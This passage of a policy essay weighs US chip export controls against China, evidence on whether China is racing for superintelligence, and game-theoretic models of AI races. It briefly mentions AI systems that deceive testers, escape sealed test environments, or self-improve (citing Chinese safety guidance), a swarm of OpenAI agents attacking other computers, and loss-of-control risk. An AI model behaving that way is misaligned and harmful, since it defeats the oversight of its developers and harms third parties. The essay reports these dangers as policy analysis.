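The theory depends on a steady shortage, but Washington has not maintained one. The October 2022 controls restricted chips above performance thresholds, which the Commerce Department later revised to cover more chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban later that year.

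In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that selling China less advanced chips would serve American security by discouraging China from developing its own. He largely persuaded Trump and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*.

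Beijing then restricted the imports. In July 2026 American officials described H200 exports to China as "minimal". Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a small sum for a company that expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. Around 600,000 more H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery even before that.

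Meanwhile the administration was arguing over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Trump approved action three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, while Lutnick held it up. At the November meeting Lutnick warned that the step would start a trade war, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Trump later suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

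On 16 November the Commerce Department finally issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*), so its effect depends largely on him, and he had resisted the crackdown. Later that month the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. The export-control expert Chris McGuire objected that the listing "has ZERO effect" because the department had left out a key provision (Raw Story, 2026, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*).

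Beijing called the new rule economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no breakthrough. Their governments have until 10 January to extend the trade truce. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that some Democrats want stricter chip controls when the new Congress sits in January, so the policy may change again within weeks.

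### What would have happened without the controls?

The measured lag can't show whether the controls helped, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be if it had had free access to American chips after 2022. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, a few months after the first controls, so it has no earlier baseline. If the lag is seven months and Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have been three months behind, the controls added four months to the American lead. But if the shortage forced those companies to find better methods that they would otherwise have missed, they might have been nine months behind without it, and the controls shortened the lead by two months.

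Supporters of the controls can point out that advanced chips are the most obvious thing China is short of. It has many good engineers and plenty of electricity, and some of its AI companies can raise money easily. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Yet its best model was still six months behind.

Chinese companies also seem to value American chips highly, judging by their behaviour. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports. That range roughly indicates how much Nvidia hardware was going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. At the last quarter's pace, licensed H200 sales to China would have been about $10 billion a year. So the chips Chinese companies rented abroad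 were probably worth several times those sold to China under licence, and the controls on direct sales left this larger route open for much of 2026.

The most direct evidence that the controls can work came after Washington moved against that route. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia were left with spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. This evidence covers only a couple of weeks, and a company that misses a deadline has reason to blame Washington. But if the shortage did not matter, Chinese companies should have been able to switch to other chips easily.

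Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei its customers. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's weaker chips. Once Washington cuts off the supply, the developer has to rewrite it, and its purchases pay for Huawei's next chip. Other developers can then use its code, which makes switching easier for them. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese companies have kept pace with American ones despite the controls, and that the controls have cost chip companies outside China hundreds of billions of dollars. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, attributes part of China's recent progress to its researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware, and doubts that the controls are achieving their aim.

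Beijing's refusal of the H200s is the most striking evidence on this side. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are better than Huawei's, and there are three times as many of them as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Beijing must care a great deal about independence to leave them in a warehouse while Chinese companies are short of compute. Washington's reversals have probably strengthened that resolve, because an industry can't safely depend on a supplier that may lose its licence at any time.

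But the refusal also weakens Huang's argument for selling. Beijing turned the chips away after Washington had agreed to supply them, so offering China good American chips was not enough to keep it dependent on them. China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set targets for domestic production. The controls have very likely sped up that effort, but it is unclear by how much, and relaxing them now would probably not slow it down.

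The controls may therefore be slowing Chinese AI now while making China harder to slow later. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on timing. If the most dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, as Amodei expects, a delay now matters more than influence over China's chip supply in the 2030s. If the competition lasts for decades, Huawei's growth could matter more than a few months of lead.

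The next year should provide better evidence, because Chinese companies depend on American chips to different degrees. Z.ai appears to rely heavily on rented Nvidia hardware, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's. If the new rule is enforced and Z.ai falls further behind while DeepSeek holds its position, the shortage of Nvidia chips is slowing Chinese companies and Huawei's chips are a workable substitute. If both fall further behind, the controls are working and Chinese chips have not yet made up for them. If neither falls further behind, compute matters less than supporters of the controls think, or the companies have found another way to get it.

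Researchers would need to make the comparison with unpublished tests and check the weights of new models for traces of the chips that trained them. They would also have to allow for distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences against it in October, only weeks before the chip rule, so if a Chinese company falls behind in 2027, the cause could be a shortage of chips or of Claude's answers to train on.

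## Is China racing for superintelligence?

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to eight months, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether the two countries have the same goal. An "AI race" can mean that China wants to lead the world in AI, that it is catching up, or that its government has a programme to reach superintelligence first. There is strong evidence that China wants to lead, mixed evidence that it is catching up, and little evidence of a state superintelligence programme.

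### China's ambition to lead

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article, traces American fears of losing the race back to that announcement.

Beijing's later plans seek leadership through wide use of AI and industrial scale. The most important is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council (2025) launched to apply AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. It sets targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It also covers crop breeding, farm drones, elder care and government paperwork. A related plan for manufacturing, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls for industrial scale that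 ranks "among the highest in the world" and for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

Beijing also wants influence abroad. In AI Plus, the State Council describes AI as an "international public good" and promises to help developing countries build up their own AI. Open-source models are one of Beijing's main tools for gaining influence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that these models earn China goodwill and let it benefit from what foreign developers build on them.

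Some Chinese scholars want the government to push harder. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong is more modest and thinks China should stay roughly level with the United States in the most urgent areas rather than try to crush it, according to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Both treat AI as a contest with the United States, though neither speaks for the government.

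### Is China catching up?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has widened and narrowed since 2023, with no steady decline. Even a small gap would be weak evidence that China is trying to overtake the United States, because a country could stay a few months behind for years without trying to be first. Following is cheaper than leading, since a company can copy a method that others have shown to work, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

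China may also be competing mainly in areas other than superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". The AI Plus targets fit that description because they measure how widely people use AI, not how good the best model is.

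### Looking for a state programme

Claims that Beijing has a secret AI project are older than ChatGPT. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

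The Manhattan Project brought money, scientists and materials under government control to build one weapon. A similar Chinese project to build superintelligence would presumably concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories at state expense. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of a major investment in such a project.

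Parts of AI Plus could still help a push for superintelligence. The State Council wants breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and better national coordination of data centres. But it says it wants compute to be cheap, easy to use and open to all, which would spread chips among many users. Transformer notes that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI". The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

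Spending also suggests that China has no central project. In July 2025 President Xi warned local governments against investing too much in AI, and in August Zhang Kailin, an official at China's planning agency, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in the industry. Asianet Newsable's *China Warns Against 'Disorderly' AI Race* reports that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek had paid for their own expansion that year, although the government had also announced a venture capital fund for the industry.

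Alexandr Wang, while head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so his claim could be true today only if it excluded private spending.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies share this goal with OpenAI and Anthropic but have had much less money to pursue it. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Z.ai's market value has risen steeply since then, which should make it easier for the company to raise more.

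Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), both think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, whereas many American developers expect to reach it mainly by training language models with more compute. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that the idea does not drive Communist Party policy or most investment.

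Some evidence suggests that China is racing for superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that Beijing told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice suggests that Beijing regards its researchers' knowledge as a strategic asset. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. The bank's money could also support an industry of many companies without creating a single project to build superintelligence.

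None of this rules out a secret programme. China would find it hard to hide a very large data centre but much easier to hide what it was used for, because the same building can serve Alibaba's customers one month and train a secret model the next.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that is now a book chapter, makes the best-known case against the claim that China is racing the United States to artificial superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. He writes in the conclusion, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that China wants to lead in AI or that it competes with the United States.

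His case rests partly on the lack of evidence from China of such a race and partly on who in America benefits from the claim that there is one. He and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation. A Transformer article gives examples, drawing on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times when it advised the Trump administration on AI policy, including when it argued for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

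These examples show that American companies have found the race story useful, but it could still be true. Some people who tell it, including Amodei, are worried about safety or repression and have asked for more regulation. The Wire China essay and the Transformer article both come from Ó hÉigeartaigh's circle of co-authors, so they don't independently confirm his claim about China. That claim depends mostly on evidence of Chinese plans and spending. The evidence supports him, though much of it dates from 2025 and early 2026.

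The American government does not clearly seem to be racing for superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Di wants something similar for China. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington would hardly have allowed H200 sales to China if it had consistently believed it was in such a race.

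### Intentions and capabilities

Supporters of the controls can accept most of this and still want to keep them. Governments can hide their intentions, and officials write public plans with an audience in mind. Leaders can change their minds in months, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. A cautious American government would therefore prepare for what China could do.

If Beijing decided in 2028 that superintelligence was within reach, it would already have companies close behind the American leaders and the data centres built for AI Plus. It could order the companies to pool their chips and researchers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, expects China to watch American AI development closely. It also warns that a small lead could grow rapidly once a developer automates AI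 research. In that case, the United States might act too late if it waited for proof of a Chinese programme.

This is a strong reply, so China's lack of a programme today does not settle the policy. It is still somewhat reassuring that a sudden Chinese sprint would start far behind in compute, because pooling chips does not create more of them. Supporters of the controls can fairly answer that the controls are one reason for the shortage.

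Treating China's intentions as irrelevant weakens the reply, because nothing Beijing said or did, short of giving up its AI industry, could then justify relaxing the controls. Those intentions may also depend on what Washington does. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

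### What Beijing says about the dangers

Chinese officials have become more explicit about advanced AI since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. In July of that year Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for global solidarity to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. It also sought common technical standards. These were broad aims that almost any government could endorse. (China later built an international body around its approach, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO.)

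The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers more specific dangers. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these include AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September 2026, China's internet regulator separately urged vigilance over frontier models that bypass the sealed environments meant to contain them.

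These warnings are some evidence that Chinese officials don't regard self-improving AI as science fiction, but they don't show what Beijing is trying to build. Several American AI companies are pursuing a technology they fear, and a government could do the same. Officials who understand how AI could speed up its own development may also understand why being first could matter.

The framework is guidance, so developers need not follow it. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some must pass security assessments and register their services before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research might also escape the rules, and a developer racing towards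 superintelligence would have good reason to keep its model internal. The rules also do not give an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training. Amodei has proposed such a role for American companies, but American law does not require it either.

### Containment and the call to slow down

Beijing describes American restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. When American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, the commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said many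 AI companies use the technique, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

The charge that Washington is trying to contain China has some basis, since Raimondo said openly that the United States would not let China catch up. That aim also gives Beijing a reason to develop domestic chips and software whether or not it wants superintelligence. A Chinese drive for self-reliance is therefore poor evidence of a race, although the chips it produces could later be used in one.

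On 14 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected Amodei's argument, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. Many readers took this as a refusal to slow down. Zhao reads it more narrowly, as an answer to Amodei's description of China as a threat, because Guo took no position on any particular way of slowing development. Within days, the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI.

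Amodei's package would have been a bad deal for Beijing even if Beijing shared all his fears. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead, and if it also cut off chips and stopped distillation, that lead would probably grow. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by both its safety benefits and its effect on the competition. Beijing's reaction in September is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown proposal that did not also try to keep China behind.

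## Does treating AI as an arms race make it more dangerous?

China may not be racing for superintelligence, but an American policy that assumes a race could still change how both countries build AI. Arms-race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that only one can win. Its critics fear that it makes every precaution look like a step towards defeat.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

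In an arms race, two rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, objected to using the term for AI in *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021) because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology tend to agree with him about AI as a whole, but accept that military uses of AI could set off an arms race.

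A new missile strengthens its owner mainly by making other countries less secure, whereas an AI system that finds tumours earlier in Shanghai does not harm American patients and may help them. A government that treats every Chinese advance as an American loss will try to stop some that it has no reason to fear. But the same chips can read medical scans and guide drones, so Washington cannot easily restrict only the military uses, and competition over a general-purpose technology can still be dangerous.

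"Security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race": steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Washington restricted chip sales partly because it feared what the Chinese military might do with AI. Beijing saw the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back and pushed harder to make its own chips. American officials can read that push as hostile ambition and tighten the controls again. The cycle can continue even if neither government wants to dominate the other.

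The two terms also suggest different remedies. A country in an arms race tries to go faster, while a country in a security dilemma has reason to show its rival what it is and isn't doing. Such reassurance is harder with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. "Security dilemma" implies that both sides would hold back if they felt safe, so people who think Beijing is determined to dominate will reject the term.

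### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed mathematically how a race can lead developers to neglect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

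The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. To overtake, the follower must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then succeeds with a probability of almost s − D, and its own success is worth 1. Overtaking therefore pays if

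s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader's safety level can be at most D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can't exceed 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, and the follower gains nothing by reducing safety to overtake.

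Now suppose that the United States leads and that export controls widen its gap to 0.3. The effect on safety depends on how much hostility the controls cause:

| Situation | Gap (D) | Enmity (e) | Highest affordable safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls, somewhat more enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
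| Controls, much more enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. In the model, controls make the race safer only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. In this example they widen the gap by half, so they make the race more dangerous if they raise enmity by more than half.

The gap is the leader's head start divided by the time a developer could save by dropping every precaution. If that would save ten months, a two-month lead is a gap of 0.2. If Chinese developers could save only five months by abandoning safety, an American lead of six to eight months would be a gap of more than 1, and the leader could take every precaution, however hostile the two sides were. If Astral Codex Ten is right that safety measures take little time, the real situation may be closer to this case. If abandoning safety would save two and a half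 years, the same lead would be a gap of about a quarter. Nobody has measured the time saved, so it is unclear from the model whether the present lead is long enough.

If the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, all teams know them and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. Halving enmity reduces the two-team figure to about 42 percent. The researchers suggest that countries could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

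More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from two-thirds to a half. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the case for letting the United States and China see each other's data centres. But when enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the others' capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

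### What the model leaves out

In the model, every pair of teams has the same level of enmity, but American AI companies compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones. How cautious Anthropic can be may therefore depend less on its gap with Chinese companies than on its smaller gap with OpenAI or Google, which restricting chip sales to China does not widen.

The model also leaves out courts, customers and regulators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds penalties and rewards to a different race model. In that model, strong punishment of unsafe developers improves safety even when it is inefficient, but very effective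 punishment can hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Governments can penalize their own companies this way, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China.

Each team also makes a single choice, so it cannot respond to its rival's moves, steal its rival's work or attack it. The model caps enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Some officials might come close to that view. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

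### When the follower gambles

*Racing to the Precipice* models a two-team race in which a wider gap between the teams always makes the race safer, because the follower gives up and only the leader's precautions matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which the follower may also deploy a dangerous technology. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks, and a disaster would harm both.

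If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a close race. But a capable follower that strongly fears defeat will cut corners because it sees no other way to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Chinese developers are only slightly weaker than American ones, which makes the second case worrying. Controls could increase the danger if they left China a few months behind and much more hostile, but they might reduce it if they left China far behind. The model therefore shows that a longer American lead is not automatically safer. It is a poor guide to how strict the controls should be, because nobody knows how far behind China would have to be for the danger to fall.

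The same paper finds that safety research can increase risk. Suppose a developer can release a well-tested system with a 1 percent chance of disaster or a more powerful one with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the tested one. Research then halves the powerful system's risk to 10 percent, and the developer releases it because it now seems safe enough. The chance of disaster has risen from 1 to 10 percent. This can happen only if the developer would otherwise have held the powerful system back. If it was going to release that system anyway, the research halves the risk.

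Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for controlling AI. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would do the most good if both countries were already racing. If one was holding back out of caution, the same help might encourage it to go ahead.

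There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

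Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would take more care when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent. In a further analysis of data from 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

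These patterns fit the idea that followers gamble, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their main analysis but not in another. And the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. If governments and companies behave like these players, keeping China behind would encourage Chinese developers to take risks, and seeing American developers act cautiously would encourage them to be careful.

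### Overtaken, at war or out of control

The formal models include only one kind of bad outcome, but Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence: China could win, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. But losing would be a catastrophe only if the winner's advantage lasted, and there is reason to doubt it would. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

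In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also doubts that a lead would last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Scores like these can exaggerate how fast a gap is closing, but even the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI reports is short. If rivals can copy each advance within months, racing achieves little, but being overtaken does little lasting harm either. Being overtaken becomes a serious danger if AI learns to improve itself so fast that a small lead turns into a permanent one.

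A race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI may leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that feared it was losing might let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI also makes military strength harder to judge, so both sides might expect to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might strike first. The dispute over Taiwan makes the island an obvious place for the two countries to fight.

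Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to think war unlikely. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. It is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like ordinary computing. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear forces could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The danger of war would grow sharply if one government could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, because waiting would then seem riskier than attacking.

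Losing control of AI is a different danger because it threatens the winner of the race too. Rendall and colleagues argue that developers can build very powerful AI faster if they ignore safety. A race would leave less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

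The likelihood of a loss of control is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar argument about lost time and secrecy, but it is not independent support, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote it, also wrote the 2026 paper with a third researcher. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion from the study of regulation, arguing that a country that removes its safety rules to win also removes the tools it would need to control advanced AI.

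The case against racing is strongest if both countries would slow down together. It is weaker if the United States would have to slow down alone, because a less careful developer might then reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly for this reason, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead for safety.

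### Has race language changed what governments do?

American officials have often cited competition when opposing AI regulation. According to Abiri, an executive order of January 2025 treated safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

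Companies have argued similarly. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Abiri calls the belief behind such statements, that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI, the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a lot, and a country that gets ahead without safeguards is safer as a result. Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness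 were generally small. But the cost of installing filters in a factory is an imperfect guide to the cost of holding back an AI model for months of tests. He also disputes the third assumption, arguing that removing safeguards exposes a country to cyberattacks and disinformation, and later to biological weapons built with the help of AI.

Abiri's argument applies much less to export controls. Washington can deny chips to China and still require American companies to test their models thoroughly. A government that believes it is in an AI race may want both chip controls and deregulation, but neither policy requires the other.

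It is harder to show that race language caused any of these decisions. Companies often resist regulation, and citing China sounds less selfish than citing profit. Congress did not enact the ten-year ban, even though its supporters invoked China. Trump also has other objections to regulation. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed global rules because they might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety at the same meeting.

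Opposition to regulation would exist without race language, but the language probably strengthens it. It may have the most influence on politicians who would otherwise support safety rules. They can ignore a company's complaints about costs, but they take a political risk if they ignore a warning that their country will lose to China.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their work in 2026 while competing with each other and with Chinese companies, which suggests that a race does not force leading companies to neglect safety. Anthropic made a sacrifice by delaying the training of its next model, because its American rivals were so close.

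The pauses show that competition leaves companies some choice. One likely reason is that a company suffers some of the consequences of its own mistakes. If an AI system attacks somebody else's computers, as a swarm of OpenAI's agents did, its developer may lose customers and face lawsuits or new laws. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out these consequences and covers only a disaster that is equally bad for every team. A company that expects smaller accidents to hurt it has a reason to be careful even if it cares only about itself.

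But OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, and leaders risk the least by waiting. Their pauses are poor evidence of what a company in fifth place would do, or a Chinese laboratory that was short of chips and several months behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which the follower gambles, and Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment both suggest that companies further back would be less careful. The pauses were also limited, and a company would face a harder test if it stopped for several months and a rival overtook it.

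Amodei's position shows how treating AI as an arms race can limit caution without preventing it. He has asked companies to slow down, but only as far as the lead over China allows. If he thought a Chinese lead was less dangerous, he could accept a longer slowdown on the same evidence about AI's risks.

### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

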